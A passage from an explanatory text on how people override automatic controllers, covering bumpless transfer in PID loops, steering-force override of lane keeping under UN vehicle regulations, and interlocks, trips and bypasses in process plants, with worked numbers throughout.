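So far the setpoint has stayed at 60%. When the controller takes over with the valve at 65% and the level at 58%, it starts smoothly and then opens the valve further until the level is back at 60%. If the operator lowered the level to 58% on purpose, the controller has undone that change.

Engineers use "bumpless" for both this behaviour and its opposite. In *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* (McMillan, 2015), a discussion published by the International Society of Automation (ISA), engineer Brian Hrankowsky describes two usages in his company's plants. He estimates that 99% of the time, people mean that the output doesn't jump and that the setpoint matches the measurement at the moment of transfer, so the controller does nothing until one of them changes. The other 1% of the time, they mean only that the output doesn't jump.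 The controller keeps its old setpoint and begins correcting the error from the current valve position.

The difference comes from setpoint tracking, an option that makes the setpoint follow the measurement while the loop is in manual. It is independent of output tracking, which corrects I as described above. In the example, the four combinations work out as follows.

| Tracking in manual | Setpoint | I | First command | What follows |
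|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (I frozen) | 60% | 40 | 44 | Level falls, then returns to 60% |
| Output only | 60% | 61 | 65 | Valve opens slowly, level returns to 60% |
| Output and setpoint | 58% | 65 | 65 | Valve and level stay where they are |
| Setpoint only (I frozen) | 58% | 40 | 40 | Level falls, then returns to 58% |

Process-control consultant Greg McMillan says that no transfer should make the output jump, whatever the setpoint, and that setpoint tracking is a separate choice that depends on the process and its operators. This usage is clearer because a smooth return concerns the first second after the handoff, while accepting the operator's correction affects where the process ends up an hour later.

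Output tracking alone may even make the conflict harder to notice. An operator who sees a valve drop suddenly from 65 to 44 knows at once that something is wrong. But a valve that opens by 0.04 points a second moves less than 2.5 points in the first minute, and the operator may have turned to another screen by then.

Setpoint tracking suits an operator who has used manual control to find a better operating point, because that point automatically becomes the new setpoint. A driver does much the same by accelerating to a comfortable speed and pressing the cruise control's set button.

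Setpoint tracking is the wrong choice when something other than the current process value determines the target. Hrankowsky gives the example of packaged equipment whose recipe fixes the setpoint, where starting and stopping the machine only changes the controller's mode. Similarly, a plant might put a pH controller in manual whenever the feed pump stops, only to avoid windup. The pH may drift during the stoppage, and setpoint tracking would make the drifted value the controller's target, even though the treated water still has to meet the same limit afterwards.

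The option also records only a measurement. If the level is rising through 58% on its way to 62% when the operator presses Auto, the setpoint becomes 58%, which nobody chose. If the operator wanted 58% only until the technician had finished, the controller will still hold it until somebody changes it back, because neither setting records why the operator stepped in.

McMillan describes a third arrangement for start-ups and batch processes. With setpoint tracking on, the loop returns to automatic with no error, and a program then moves the setpoint to the desired value at the right time. Moving the setpoint from 58% to 60% immediately adds 4 points to the command through the proportional term. If the setpoint had been 60% all along, the integral would have taken 100 seconds to add the same amount. The sudden valve movement can disturb other users of the same supply and worry operators even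 when it does no harm. McMillan suggests limiting how fast the valve can move.

Setpoint tracking is off by default in Rockwell's PIDE block, so a plant that uses "bumpless" in Hrankowsky's majority sense has to switch it on. An operator who moves between plants therefore can't assume that the Auto button does the same thing in both.

### What the method needs

Back-calculation works only if the control law is known. The PI formula has one stored unknown, so one equation is enough to find it, but larger controllers have more stored values to set. *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes digital controllers that calculate each command from several past measurements, commands and setpoints. The program has to fill in all of these before the transfer. If the measurement stays constant during that time and the controller has integral action, it will then reproduce the operator's command. Åström and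 Murray extend the idea to controllers that use a model to estimate the process state. The estimator has to receive the command that actually reached the process, or its estimate will be wrong.

Knowing the control law includes knowing how the program stores its integral total. A program can store the sum of past errors and multiply it by K/Ti each time, or it can store I itself, already in valve points. The two methods behave identically until someone changes the gain K. The chapter *Implementation*, from the same textbook as *PID Control*, warns about changing the gain of a running controller. Suppose I is 61 and an engineer raises K from 2 to 3. With the first method, the stored sum of 3,050 now gives an I of 91.5, and the whole command jumps from 65 to 97.5. With the second, the command rises only to 67, and subtracting 2 from I removes that rise.

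The stored state must also be readable, and the program must be able to overwrite it. Rockwell Automation's *Proportional Integral Derivative (PID)* lists the contents of the controller's memory, with the accumulated integral in the first slot. A technician who finds 40 there can work out on paper that the valve will drop to 44, before anyone presses Auto. (The history that an AI agent carries into a resumed run is mostly text, and no equation gives the right value for it.)

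Finally, the controller needs an accurate reading of the actuator's position. When an operator moves the valve from a hand station that bypasses the controller, Rockwell's PID instruction takes the station's output as an input called the tieback and sets I so that its own output matches. If that signal is stuck at 40 while the valve is at 65, back-calculation gives an I of 36, and the valve drops by 25 points on its return to automatic, which is worse than no tracking at all. The PIDE block has a separate input for reporting a failed feedback signal. Where no measurement exists, *PID Control* allows a mathematical model of the actuator. This works for a known limit such as fully open, but the model can't detect that somebody has turned a handwheel.

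A good position signal can replace a controller's lost memory. When a Rockwell controller starts up, the PIDE block normally takes its first output from the value the output module reports it is already sending. A PI controller that has lost its stored state can rebuild its integral term from that value and the current level reading.

Returning to automatic is harder when one controller sets the target for another. Suppose the level controller sets the target for a flow controller, which moves the valve. If an operator puts the flow controller in manual, the level controller's output no longer reaches the valve, and its integral can wind up even though its own mode hasn't changed. The PIDE block therefore signals the upper controller when the lower one stops following it. The upper controller's output then follows the lower one's setpoint until they reconnect. If the engineer forgets to connect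 this signal, the pair will bump when they reconnect, even if each controller is correctly set up on its own.

A rate limit on the valve gives some protection and requires less knowledge. At half a point a second, it would spread the drop from 65 to 44 over about 40 seconds, whichever controller commanded it. The operator would have time to react, but the valve would still move the wrong way. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) comes closer to a general solution by switching between a PI controller and a quite different control law, both of which send only changes in the command to one shared integrator. The transfers were smooth both when the process was at rest and when it was still moving.

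Software could treat almost any controller this way, by adding the changes in its output to the valve's last position. In the example, the first command would always be 65, and every later command would be 21 points higher than the controller's own calculation. A PI controller would gradually compensate for that shift, because its integral term keeps changing until the error is gone. Without integral action, the shift would remain indefinitely, as the tank's bias of 61 did.

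## Steering force as the override signal in lane keeping

Lane keeping steers a car between the markings on the road, and a driver overrides it by turning the wheel. The driver doesn't set a selector first, so software has to infer from the force on the wheel whether the driver means to take over. The driver's hands and the lane-keeping motor act on the same shaft, so both can steer at once, whereas the pump's selector gave control authority to one party at a time.

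### Measuring the driver's effort

In a typical car with electric power steering, a slim steel rod called a torsion bar joins the steering wheel to the rest of the column. It twists slightly when the driver turns the wheel, and a sensor converts the twist into a torque reading. Torque is force multiplied by distance from the centre. A push of 10 newtons (N), about the weight of a litre of water, at the rim of a wheel with a 19 cm radius produces 1.9 newton-metres (N·m).

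The power-steering motor uses this reading to assist in the direction the driver is turning. Lane keeping sends the same motor a second command, which a controller calculates from camera images of the lane markings. The setpoint is usually the middle of the lane.

The torsion bar can twist even when the driver does not intend to steer. An arm resting on the right side of the rim with a weight of 10 N produces a steady torque of 1.9 N·m. A pothole jolts the front wheels and twists the bar from below while the driver is only holding on. The sensor also gives a reading when the motor turns an untouched steering wheel, because the bar has to accelerate the wheel's mass. With a moment of inertia of 0.04 kg·m² and an angular acceleration of 20 rad/s², the reading is 0.8 N·m.

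A torque reading near zero is also ambiguous, because the driver may be holding the wheel and happy with the car's path, or may have fallen asleep. A car that relies on torque to detect hands may therefore repeatedly warn an attentive driver who is holding the wheel lightly. Some cars have touch sensors in the rim for this reason.

### Choosing a threshold

A lane-keeping system might switch off when the driver's torque on the steering wheel exceeds 3 N·m. A threshold of 1.5 N·m would catch gentler corrections, but an arm resting on the wheel would also switch the system off, leaving nobody steering if the driver didn't notice. A threshold of 7 N·m would make accidental overrides rare, but the driver would have to push with 37 N to override the system.

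Filtering and a minimum duration both help. A filter smooths the signal so that short spikes shrink. With a time constant of 0.1 seconds, a pothole kick of 8 N·m lasting 0.04 seconds reaches only 2.6 N·m after filtering. The software can also wait until the filtered torque has stayed above 3 N·m for 0.2 seconds. Together they give these results:

| Event | Torque at the sensor | Response | Correct? |
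|---|---|---|---|
| Pothole kick | 8 N·m for 0.04 s | Keeps steering | Yes |
| Arm resting on the rim | 1.9 N·m, steady | Keeps steering | Yes |
| Gentle correction | 2.5 N·m for 1 s | Keeps steering | No, a missed override |
| Firm correction | 4 N·m for 1 s | Yields after 0.34 s | Yes |
| Emergency swerve | 8 N·m for 1 s | Yields after 0.25 s | Yes |
| Knee wedged against the rim | 4 N·m, steady | Yields after 0.34 s | No, an accidental override |

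For the first second, the knee and the firm correction produce the same sensor signal, so filtering cannot separate them. A longer wait would rule out more accidental inputs but delay every real override, and at 100 km/h the car already travels 9 metres in 0.34 seconds. A second, higher threshold recovers some of that time. If the system yields as soon as the filtered torque passes 6 N·m, the emergency swerve overrides the system in 0.14 seconds.

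The delay is less serious than it would be for an electrical switch, because the driver's torque turns the shaft before any software classifies it. If the motor is pushing right with 2 N·m and the driver pushes left with 4, the car goes left. The software determines only how long the motor keeps resisting.

The driver can override lane keeping by steering force only if the motor's resistance is limited. A power-steering motor is strong enough to turn the front wheels of a parked car, so the electronics have to cap its lane-keeping torque.

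### Letting go and coming back

Releasing the motor's torque suddenly causes a bump of its own. If the driver is pushing left with 3 N·m against a motor pushing right with 3 N·m, and the motor stops instantly, nothing opposes the driver and the car lurches left. A valve can jump in a similar way when its controller changes mode.

A designer can avoid this by fading the motor's torque as the driver pushes harder. For a driver's torque between 1 and 2.5 N·m, one possible limit on the motor's opposing torque is:

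limit = 3 − 2 × (driver's torque − 1)

When the driver applies 1 N·m, the motor may oppose with up to 3 N·m. At 2 N·m the limit falls to 1 N·m, and at 2.5 N·m it is zero. If we ignore the tyres and the help from the power steering, the driver starts to overpower the motor at about 1.7 N·m, where the driver's torque equals the motor's limit. A gentle correction of 2.5 N·m, which the threshold missed, now overrides the motor.

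The designer can also set different rates for releasing and restoring the motor's torque. If the torque can fall by 10 N·m per second but rise by only 2 N·m per second, it drops from 3 N·m to zero in 0.3 seconds and takes 1.5 seconds to return. The slow return protects a driver who briefly loosens their hold while shifting grip mid-swerve.

A smooth return can still undo what the driver did, as it could with the tank's valve. The car should drift back to the middle of the lane after the driver avoids a pothole, but it should stay where it is if the driver has moved over to give a cyclist room and relaxes their grip while still alongside. The torque looks the same in both cases. A lane-keeping controller with integral action also needs tracking during an override, or windup could make the car swing back too far when the driver lets go.

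### The 50 N ceiling

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), on steering equipment, sets a 50 N limit on the force a driver needs to override automated steering. The limit applies to ordinary lane keeping, automatic lane changes, emergency steering manoeuvres and corrective steering, which nudges a drifting car back into its lane.

A force of 50 N produces a torque of 9.5 N·m on the wheel with a 19 cm radius and 11.25 N·m on a lorry's wheel with a 22.5 cm radius. The torque at which a system has to yield therefore depends on the size of the wheel as well as on the rule.

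The ceiling limits the effort a maker can demand, but a maker can demand much less. In the fading example, the motor stops resisting altogether at 2.5 N·m, or 13 N at the rim, about a quarter of what the law allows. The 3 N·m threshold corresponds to 16 N. The regulation sets neither figure, so a driver cannot use it to work out how hard to push in a particular car.

The lane-keeping test takes place in a curve because the motor may be doing almost nothing on a straight road, leaving little to override. Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* reproduces the procedure. The car travels through a marked curve at constant speed while the driver applies no force to the wheel. The driver then applies force until the car leaves its lane, and the test engineers record that force. The car passes if the force stays below 50 N, and the manufacturer must also provide documents showing that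 the limit holds across the system's whole operating range.

The sharpness of the bend affects how demanding the override test is. In the wording that Law Insider reproduces, the sideways acceleration has to be 80 to 90% of the maximum that the maker declares for the system. If that maximum is 2 m/s² and the car is travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s), the bend's radius has to be between about 350 and 390 metres, because acceleration in a bend is speed squared divided by radius. An earlier wording used the minimum value for each speed range instead, which is 0.5 m/s² at 90 km/h and gives a radius of at least 1,390 metres. The sharper bend is the better test because it makes the system steer close to its limit before anyone tries to override it.

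To test whether a driver can override corrective steering, the driver lets the car head out of its lane, waits for the system to intervene and steers against it. *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*, on the vehicle regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, describes a proposal to let testers measure the override torque with either the car's own sensor or an external device such as a steering robot. The advantage of an external device is that it doesn't depend on the sensor that the override software uses. If that sensor reads 20% low, a test that relies on it will pass a force of 60 N as 48 N.

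### Modes in Regulation 171

Newer systems that control both steering and speed fall under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver control assistance systems. The driver remains responsible and has to keep watching the road. The regulation defines driver override as "any action taken by the driver to temporarily intervene" through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering.

It also defines the system's modes. In off mode, the system cannot assist. In on mode, the driver has requested assistance, and the system is either active (providing assistance) or in stand-by (producing no control output). A system in stand-by is passive if nothing prevents it from becoming active, and inactive if some condition does, such as a road outside its limits. The modes therefore distinguish the driver's request for assistance from whether the system is providing it, much like the target and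 actual modes of a PID block.

Override doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Regulation 171 allows the system to stay active while the driver overrides it, provided the driver's input has priority. A dashboard can therefore correctly show "active" while the driver has authority over the steering. Regulation 79 has a similar provision for lane changes but describes the overridden system as in standby.

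Control returns differently depending on which control the driver used:

- If the driver brakes harder than the system, its speed control stops and cannot resume until the driver takes a separate action.
- If the driver accelerates harder than the system, speed control resumes afterwards, up to the current maximum speed.
- If the driver steers, the system must yield at no more than 50 N. It may allow small corrections, such as steering round a pothole, and the clause sets no condition for its return.

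Braking therefore works like a selector that stays in Hand, while the accelerator works like one that springs back to Auto. It makes sense for the brake override to last, because a driver who has braked for a child near the road doesn't want the car to speed up again when they release the pedal.

Regulation 171 also covers an override that ends assistance by accident. A driver whose hands are off the wheel might accelerate past the country's maximum speed limit, above which the system may not assist. If the system stopped steering then, nobody would be steering. The manufacturer must keep the situation controllable, for example by having the system continue to steer until the driver's hands are back on the wheel.

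The same reasoning applies to the rules on other ways steering support can end. When the system reaches one of its limits and a front tyre starts to cross a marking unintentionally, it must not withdraw support suddenly. After a failure, it must reduce support gradually if that is safe. The jerk it produces (the rate of change of sideways acceleration) may not average more than 5 m/s³ over any half second. Sideways acceleration can therefore change by no more than 2.5 m/s² in that time, which limits how sharply the car can steer back after an override.

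### When the car is driving

Accidental overrides become more dangerous relative to missed ones when the driver is allowed to look away. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which control steering and speed at up to 130 km/h on roads with a physical divider and no pedestrians or cyclists. The system performs the whole driving task, and the driver may be using a display for something else. If the driver's knee then knocks the wheel and cancels the automation, neither the system nor the driver is controlling the car.

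Regulation 157 requires a threshold high enough to prevent unintentional override. The threshold must include a force and a duration, and must vary with whether the driver is attentive. The system counts a driver as attentive if their gaze is mainly on the road ahead or the mirrors, or if their head movements are mainly directed towards driving. The clause gives no figure in newtons, and the manufacturer must choose the values and justify them to the assessors.

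The driver's attentiveness could help distinguish the knee from the firm correction in the earlier table. A maker might accept 3 N·m for 0.2 seconds as an override from a driver who is looking ahead, but require 6 N·m for 0.5 seconds from one who is watching a film. The higher threshold can hinder a driver who glances up at a hazard and grabs the wheel, because they may start pushing before the camera has confirmed where they are looking.

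A successful steering override switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel. The car must not then switch to ordinary lane keeping, because a driver who believed they had full control would be sharing it with another system. Regulation 157 allows corrective steering to stay on after the system switches off and gradually reduce its support while the driver gets used to steering again. Emergency braking and similar protections must stay on.

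A driver who brakes harder than the system overrides its speed control. Pressing either pedal beyond a threshold, or using the indicator, starts a transition demand, the procedure for asking the driver to take over. Switching the system off with a button must take an action that is hard to do by accident, such as pressing it twice, and the car must make sure that the driver has the steering, for example by having the button on the wheel.

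The system may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input only if it detects that the input has created an imminent risk of collision, which the regulation defines as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid. This exception makes sense when a half-asleep driver wrenches the wheel towards a lorry. But a driver may also swerve towards one danger to escape another that the sensors have missed, and the car would then resist a correct decision. The exception assumes that the system's view of the road is more reliable than the driver's at that moment.

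### Ten seconds to take over

The system issues a transition demand when it is approaching conditions it cannot handle, when it detects a relevant failure, or when the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It keeps driving in the meantime. Under Regulation 157, the warning must escalate within 4 seconds and by then include something the driver can feel. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a standstill. It must wait at least 10 seconds before starting the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure.

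At 130 km/h, a car that keeps its speed travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the system should normally aim for in this manoeuvre, then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. If an event is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, which in this example means more than half a kilometre ahead.

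During a transition demand, the driver can take over without reaching the override threshold. The system switches off once it detects that the driver is attentive and has taken hold of the wheel in response. Before the demand, the same light grip would have had no effect. The difference is sensible because once the car has asked for a handoff, a hand on the wheel is probably a response to that request, so less force is needed to establish the driver's intent.

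The difference between the regulations comes down mainly to who is supposed to be watching the road.

| | Regulation 79, lane keeping | Regulation 171 | Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is driving | Driver, with help | Driver, with help | System |
| Force to override by steering | At most 50 N | At most 50 N | Above a set force and duration, no figure given |
| Error the force rule guards against | Override too hard | Override too hard | Override too easy |
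| If the driver ignores warnings | System switches off | Car comes to a safe stop | Car comes to a standstill |

The bottom row also shows that the fallback changed from switching off lane keeping to stopping the car. In the Law Insider version of the hands-on test for Regulation 79, the driver lets go of the wheel. A visual warning must appear within 15 seconds and a sound within 30. The system switches off at most 30 seconds after that, with an emergency signal, which leaves a driver who has fainted in a car without lane keeping. Under Regulation 171, the system asks for hands back on the wheel after 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is still looking at the road, and eventually stops the car.

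### Hands off the wheel

Amendments to Regulation 171 have since relaxed the requirement to keep hands on the wheel. One set became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025) and is meant to allow systems that start manoeuvres themselves, skip the hands-on requests, or both (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024). The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a further set in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' summary of that proposal (2026) covers better driver monitoring and manoeuvres that the system starts away from motorways or while it is withholding hands-on requests. The summary mentions no change to the 50 N limit.

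Even if the limit on override force stays the same, a driver whose hands are in their lap takes longer to override the system, because they have to reach the wheel before they can push it. If that takes half a second, a car at 130 km/h covers another 18 metres. Torque also stops being useful as a sign that the driver is present, so the system has to rely more on the camera. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the improved driver monitoring in the 2026 draft but thought that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. His concern seems fair, because taking the hands off the wheel starts to make the driver's situation resemble the one in Regulation 157, while the override rule is still written for a driver who is ready to push.

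A fully autonomous car built without driver controls has no steering wheel to push, so its passengers need some other way to stop it. The UN adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous cars on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

### Driver and motor pushing together

A threshold makes override binary. Haptic shared control avoids this by having the driver and motor steer together and communicate by touch. The motor always pushes gently towards its target angle, and the driver can feel the push and either follow or resist it.

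Suppose the controller's target is a steering-wheel angle of 10° and the driver is aiming for 4°. The motor behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 0.2 N·m per degree, and so do the driver's arms, with a stiffness of 0.5. If we ignore the tyres, the wheel settles where the two torques balance:

angle = (0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) / (0.2 + 0.5) = 5.7°

Each side is then pushing with about 0.9 N·m. If the driver stiffens their arms to 2 N·m per degree, the wheel moves to 4.5°. The driver has taken a larger share of authority without changing any mode, and can give it back by relaxing. Nothing switches off, so there is no sudden release, and the driver feels a disagreement as soon as it begins. With a 3 N·m threshold, the system yields only when the driver pushes hard enough to cross it.

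The drawback of shared control is that it averages the two steering inputs. If the driver steers 6° left to avoid an obstacle straight ahead and the controller steers 6° right with equal stiffness, the wheel stays straight and the car hits the obstacle, although either plan would have worked alone. Shared control suits small disagreements about lane position, but when the disagreement is large, one side has to give way.

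Capping the motor's torque makes it easier for the driver to override the controller. At 0.2 N·m per degree, a driver who wants the wheel 40° from the controller's target would have to hold 8 N·m, or 42 N at the rim, which is legal but tiring. With a cap of 3 N·m, the resistance stops growing at 15° and never exceeds 16 N at the rim. Fading out the torque when the driver pushes hard would reduce the resistance further and give the driver full control of the steering in an emergency.

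Stiffness is harder to choose. A soft setting may be too weak to guide the driver, while a stiff one could make drivers feel the motor working against them in ordinary driving. Drivers may also get used to the motor's help and loosen their grip, which increases the motor's share of the steering at the same stiffness. If the system then fails, the driver has to supply torque they had unknowingly stopped supplying. How much drivers would loosen their grip over an hour on the motorway cannot be calculated, because it depends on habit and attention.

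Shared control also makes responsibility harder to assign. In the example, the wheel sits at 5.7°, which is neither the angle the driver wanted nor the controller's target. Investigators would have to interpret two torque records, whereas a threshold gives them a moment at which authority passed to the driver.

Regulation 171 seems to allow shared control, since the system may stay active during an override as long as the driver has priority. It is less clear whether a driver who was aiming for 4° but is at 5.7° has priority. They do in the sense that a modest push would get them to 4°. Regulation 157 requires the system to switch off after a steering override. The difference is reasonable, because sharing the wheel works when the driver is already steering, but someone who has just looked up from a film needs to know whether the car is still steering.

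### One wheel and a limited motor

Steering override works as well as it does because the driver and the motor act on the same mechanical linkage. The force the driver applies to the wheel both signals that they want control and physically helps them take it, so it still has some effect if the software misreads the signal.

Steer-by-wire cars lack this safeguard because they have no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels. A motor generates the resistance that the driver feels. The driver can still push against the motor, but the push turns the front wheels only if the electronics transmit it, so designers have to add backup circuits to do what a steel shaft did by itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 13 to the 03 series of amendments* (2025) records that the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a clarification of the requirements for steer-by-wire systems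 in June 2025.

Steering effort also varies by degree. A light touch, a correction and a swerve produce different torques, and drivers turn the wheel harder for more effect without being taught. An on-screen button has no such range, and the size of an edit to an AI agent's output is a poor measure of its importance, since changing one character may matter more than rewriting a page. Torque is an imperfect measure even in a car, and Regulation 157 relies on a camera to compensate.

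The driver can rely on that scale only if the motor's opposing force is limited. If the motor could always push back harder, the driver couldn't override it. The 50 N rule prevents this. Like the pump's selector, it applies in the same way however the controller makes its decisions, although type approval also tracks the software version. The maker still has to show that the limit holds in situations the test didn't include. This is easier if a simple piece of code after the controller caps the force, because an engineer can check that code without predicting what the controller will command.

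## Interlocks and bypasses in a process plant

A driver can nearly always overpower lane keeping by pushing hard enough on the steering wheel, but an operator in a chemical plant can't overpower an interlock. The operator may shut the plant down at any time, but after an interlock shuts it down, the operator can't simply restart it while the danger remains. The interlock takes priority because it acts only in situations that engineers worked out in advance, and because wrongly continuing to run the plant could burst a vessel. This works only if the plant controls who can switch the interlock off.

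### One vessel, four layers

Suppose a pipe feeds gas into a steel vessel built to withstand 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. A controller holds the pressure at 6 bar by moving a control valve in the pipe. *Engineering 101*, an introduction to plant control by the engineering consultancy E2G, describes three further layers behind the controller. Each should work even if the one before it fails. On this vessel, they might act as follows.

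| Pressure | Layer | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bar | Normal controller | Adjusts the control valve |
| 7 bar | Alarm and operator | Operator finds the fault or stops the feed |
| 8 bar | Safety instrumented system | Closes a separate shut-off valve |
| 10 bar | Relief valve | Opens against a spring and lets gas out |

A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and valves designed to bring the process to a safe state. The relief valve needs no sensor or logic, because the gas pushes it open.

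The gaps between these pressures give time to respond. If the control valve sticks open and the pressure climbs by 0.1 bar a minute, the operator has ten minutes between the alarm and the automatic shutdown. At 0.2 bar a second, the operator has five seconds, which is too little to be useful. At that rate, if the shut-off valve takes five seconds to close, the pressure reaches 9 bar before the flow stops.

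The shutdown therefore has to start well below the pressure it is meant to prevent. An example in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), a guide to designing these systems, overlooks this. The safety system in the example is meant to keep a vessel from exceeding 100 bar, but it closes a valve within five seconds of the pressure reaching 100 bar. If the pressure were still rising at that point, it would pass the limit before the valve had closed.

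### Permissives, trips and conflicting commands

Permissives and trips are both interlocks. A permissive is a condition that must hold before an action can start. On this vessel, a permissive might keep the shut-off valve closed unless the pipe from the relief valve to the flare, where the plant burns waste gas, is clear. A trip forces equipment into its safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, such as 8 bar.

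A permissive applies only at the start. If somebody closes the flare pipe an hour later, the permissive does nothing, so the vessel also needs a trip.

The gas has to pass through the control valve and the shut-off valve in turn, so either can stop it:

gas flows = control valve open AND shut-off valve open

The shut-off valve opens only if the permissives hold, no trip is in force and nobody has pressed the emergency stop. When commands conflict, the one that stops the gas takes priority.

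| Command | Condition at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Controller opens the control valve | Safety system has tripped | No gas flows |
| Operator opens the control valve in manual | Safety system has tripped | No gas flows |
| Operator presses emergency stop | Controller is calling for more gas | No gas flows |
| Operator presses reset | Pressure is still 8.5 bar | Shut-off valve stays closed |
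| Operator presses reset | Pressure is 6 bar, permissives hold | Shut-off valve can open |

The reset is needed because the pressure falls after a trip. Without it, the shut-off valve would reopen at 7.9 bar, the original fault would push the pressure back to 8 bar, and the cycle would repeat until something broke.

The international standard for these systems is IEC 61511. India adopted the 2003 edition word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), so the full text is free to read. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) has since replaced the 2003 edition. Clause 11.2.7 of the 2003 edition requires a tripped system to hold the safe state until somebody resets it. Clause 11.2.8 requires a manual means of shutdown, such as a push button, that works without the safety system's logic. Both clauses allow exceptions if the plant's safety specification calls for them.

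A person can trigger a shutdown but not cancel one, because an operator in a control room usually sees only instrument readings, and pressure to keep producing gives them a reason to trust the reassuring ones. A needless shutdown also normally costs much less than a burst vessel. The restriction can still force a shutdown when an operator standing beside a gauge that reads 6 bar knows that the trip's sensor has failed. False trips reduce production, and the restart that follows has its own dangers.

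A better remedy for false trips is to fit more sensors and let them vote. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a high pressure, and the sensors fail independently. If either of two sensors can trip the plant, the chance that both miss it is 0.01%, but twice as many sensors can cause a false trip. If two of three sensors must agree, the chance of a miss is about 0.03%, and a single faulty sensor can't trip the plant.

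### Why a shared part can defeat both systems

Suppose the controller and the trip use the same pressure sensor, and it sticks at 5.5 bar. The controller calculates that the pressure is half a bar too low and opens the control valve further. The real pressure passes 7, 8 and 9 bar while the reading stays at 5.5, so the fault that caused the emergency also prevents the alarm and the trip from acting.

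A shared valve has the same weakness. If it jams open, the vessel overfills with gas because the trip has no other valve to close. If one processor runs both the controller and the trip and freezes, the control valve may stay open while the trip logic is stopped. The safety system therefore needs its own sensor, valve and logic. That logic can be much simpler than the controller's, and the standard restricts which languages engineers can write it in.

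E2G treats full separation of the control and safety systems as a requirement of IEC 61511, but the 2003 edition is less strict. Clause 11.2.4 requires an ordinary control system to be separate enough that it can't compromise the safety system. Under Clause 11.2.10, the two systems can share a device whose failure would both upset the process and create a need for the trip, but only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Buying a second sensor is usually safer, because that analysis depends on an estimate of how often the shared sensor fails.

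Separate parts can still fail together, which engineers call a common cause failure. Two sensors on the same small pipe both give false readings if the pipe clogs, and a technician with a faulty test gauge can miscalibrate both. Clause 9.5.2 of the 2003 edition gives the example of deposits plugging both the relief valves and the safety system's sensors. Using different types of sensor on separate pipes reduces these failures, but doesn't help if both sensors lose a shared power supply.

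### Multiplying the layers

Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to work out how reliable a trip has to be. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then multiply by the probability that each layer fails to stop it. Here are some illustrative numbers for the vessel:

- The control loop fails and drives the pressure up once in 10 years, or 0.1 times a year.
- The operator fails to deal with the alarm 1 time in 10.
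- The relief valve fails to protect the vessel 1 time in 100.
- The company will tolerate one burst in a million years.

Without a trip, the expected frequency of bursts is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one every 10,000 years. The trip has to reduce that by a factor of 100, so it may fail at most 1 time in 100.

The standard groups these factors into safety integrity levels, or SILs. SIL 1 covers risk reduction by a factor of 10 to 100, SIL 2 covers 100 to 1,000 and SIL 3 covers 1,000 to 10,000. This trip is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and a cautious designer would choose SIL 2.

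The 2003 edition also limits how optimistic the estimates can be. Under clause 8.2.2, engineers can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If they count such a system as a protection layer, clause 9.4.2 requires them to claim a risk reduction factor of less than 10 for it.

The trip's figure of 1 in 100 depends on testing, because a broken trip can look like a working one until the plant needs it. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of 0.02 a year. If technicians test the trip every year, a fault stays hidden for six months on average, and the trip is out of action about 1% of the time. Testing every five years raises that to about 5% and multiplies the expected number of bursts by five. The test needs to cover the shut-off valve as well as the sensor, since the valve may have seized even if the sensor reads correctly.

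The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. The next table drops that assumption and shows the result if the controller's sensor causes half of the control-loop failures, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Situation | Bursts a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| All layers independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1,000,000 years |
| Alarm uses the controller's sensor | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 | About 180,000 years |
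| Deposits disable the trip and relief valve together 1 time in 1,000 | 0.1 × 0.1 × (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001) | About 91,000 years |
| Alarm and trip both use the controller's sensor | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.01 | About 2,000 years |

The plant has the same number of layers on paper in the top and bottom rows, but bursts are 500 times as frequent in the bottom row.

People can be a shared cause too. In a worked example from E2G, an operator fails to stop a transfer into a solvent tank on schedule once every ten years. The analysis assumes that an operator responding to a high-level alarm will catch nine out of ten of those lapses. To meet a target of one overfill in 10,000 years, the trip must then reduce the overfill rate by another factor of 100. But if the same person runs the transfer and answers the alarm, whatever distracted them the first time may still be distracting them.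 If they miss the alarm half the time, the trip must reduce the rate by a factor of 500.

### Taking a protection out of service

Testing a sensor can be a good reason to bypass a trip. A technician who tests the pressure sensor by feeding it a signal of 8 bar will shut the plant down unless somebody first disconnects the sensor from the trip. Under clause 3.2.4 of the 2016 edition, holding a valve's output in its normal state and running a pipe around the valve are also bypasses. The clause lists "override" as another term for a bypass, although switching a controller to manual leaves the trip in force.

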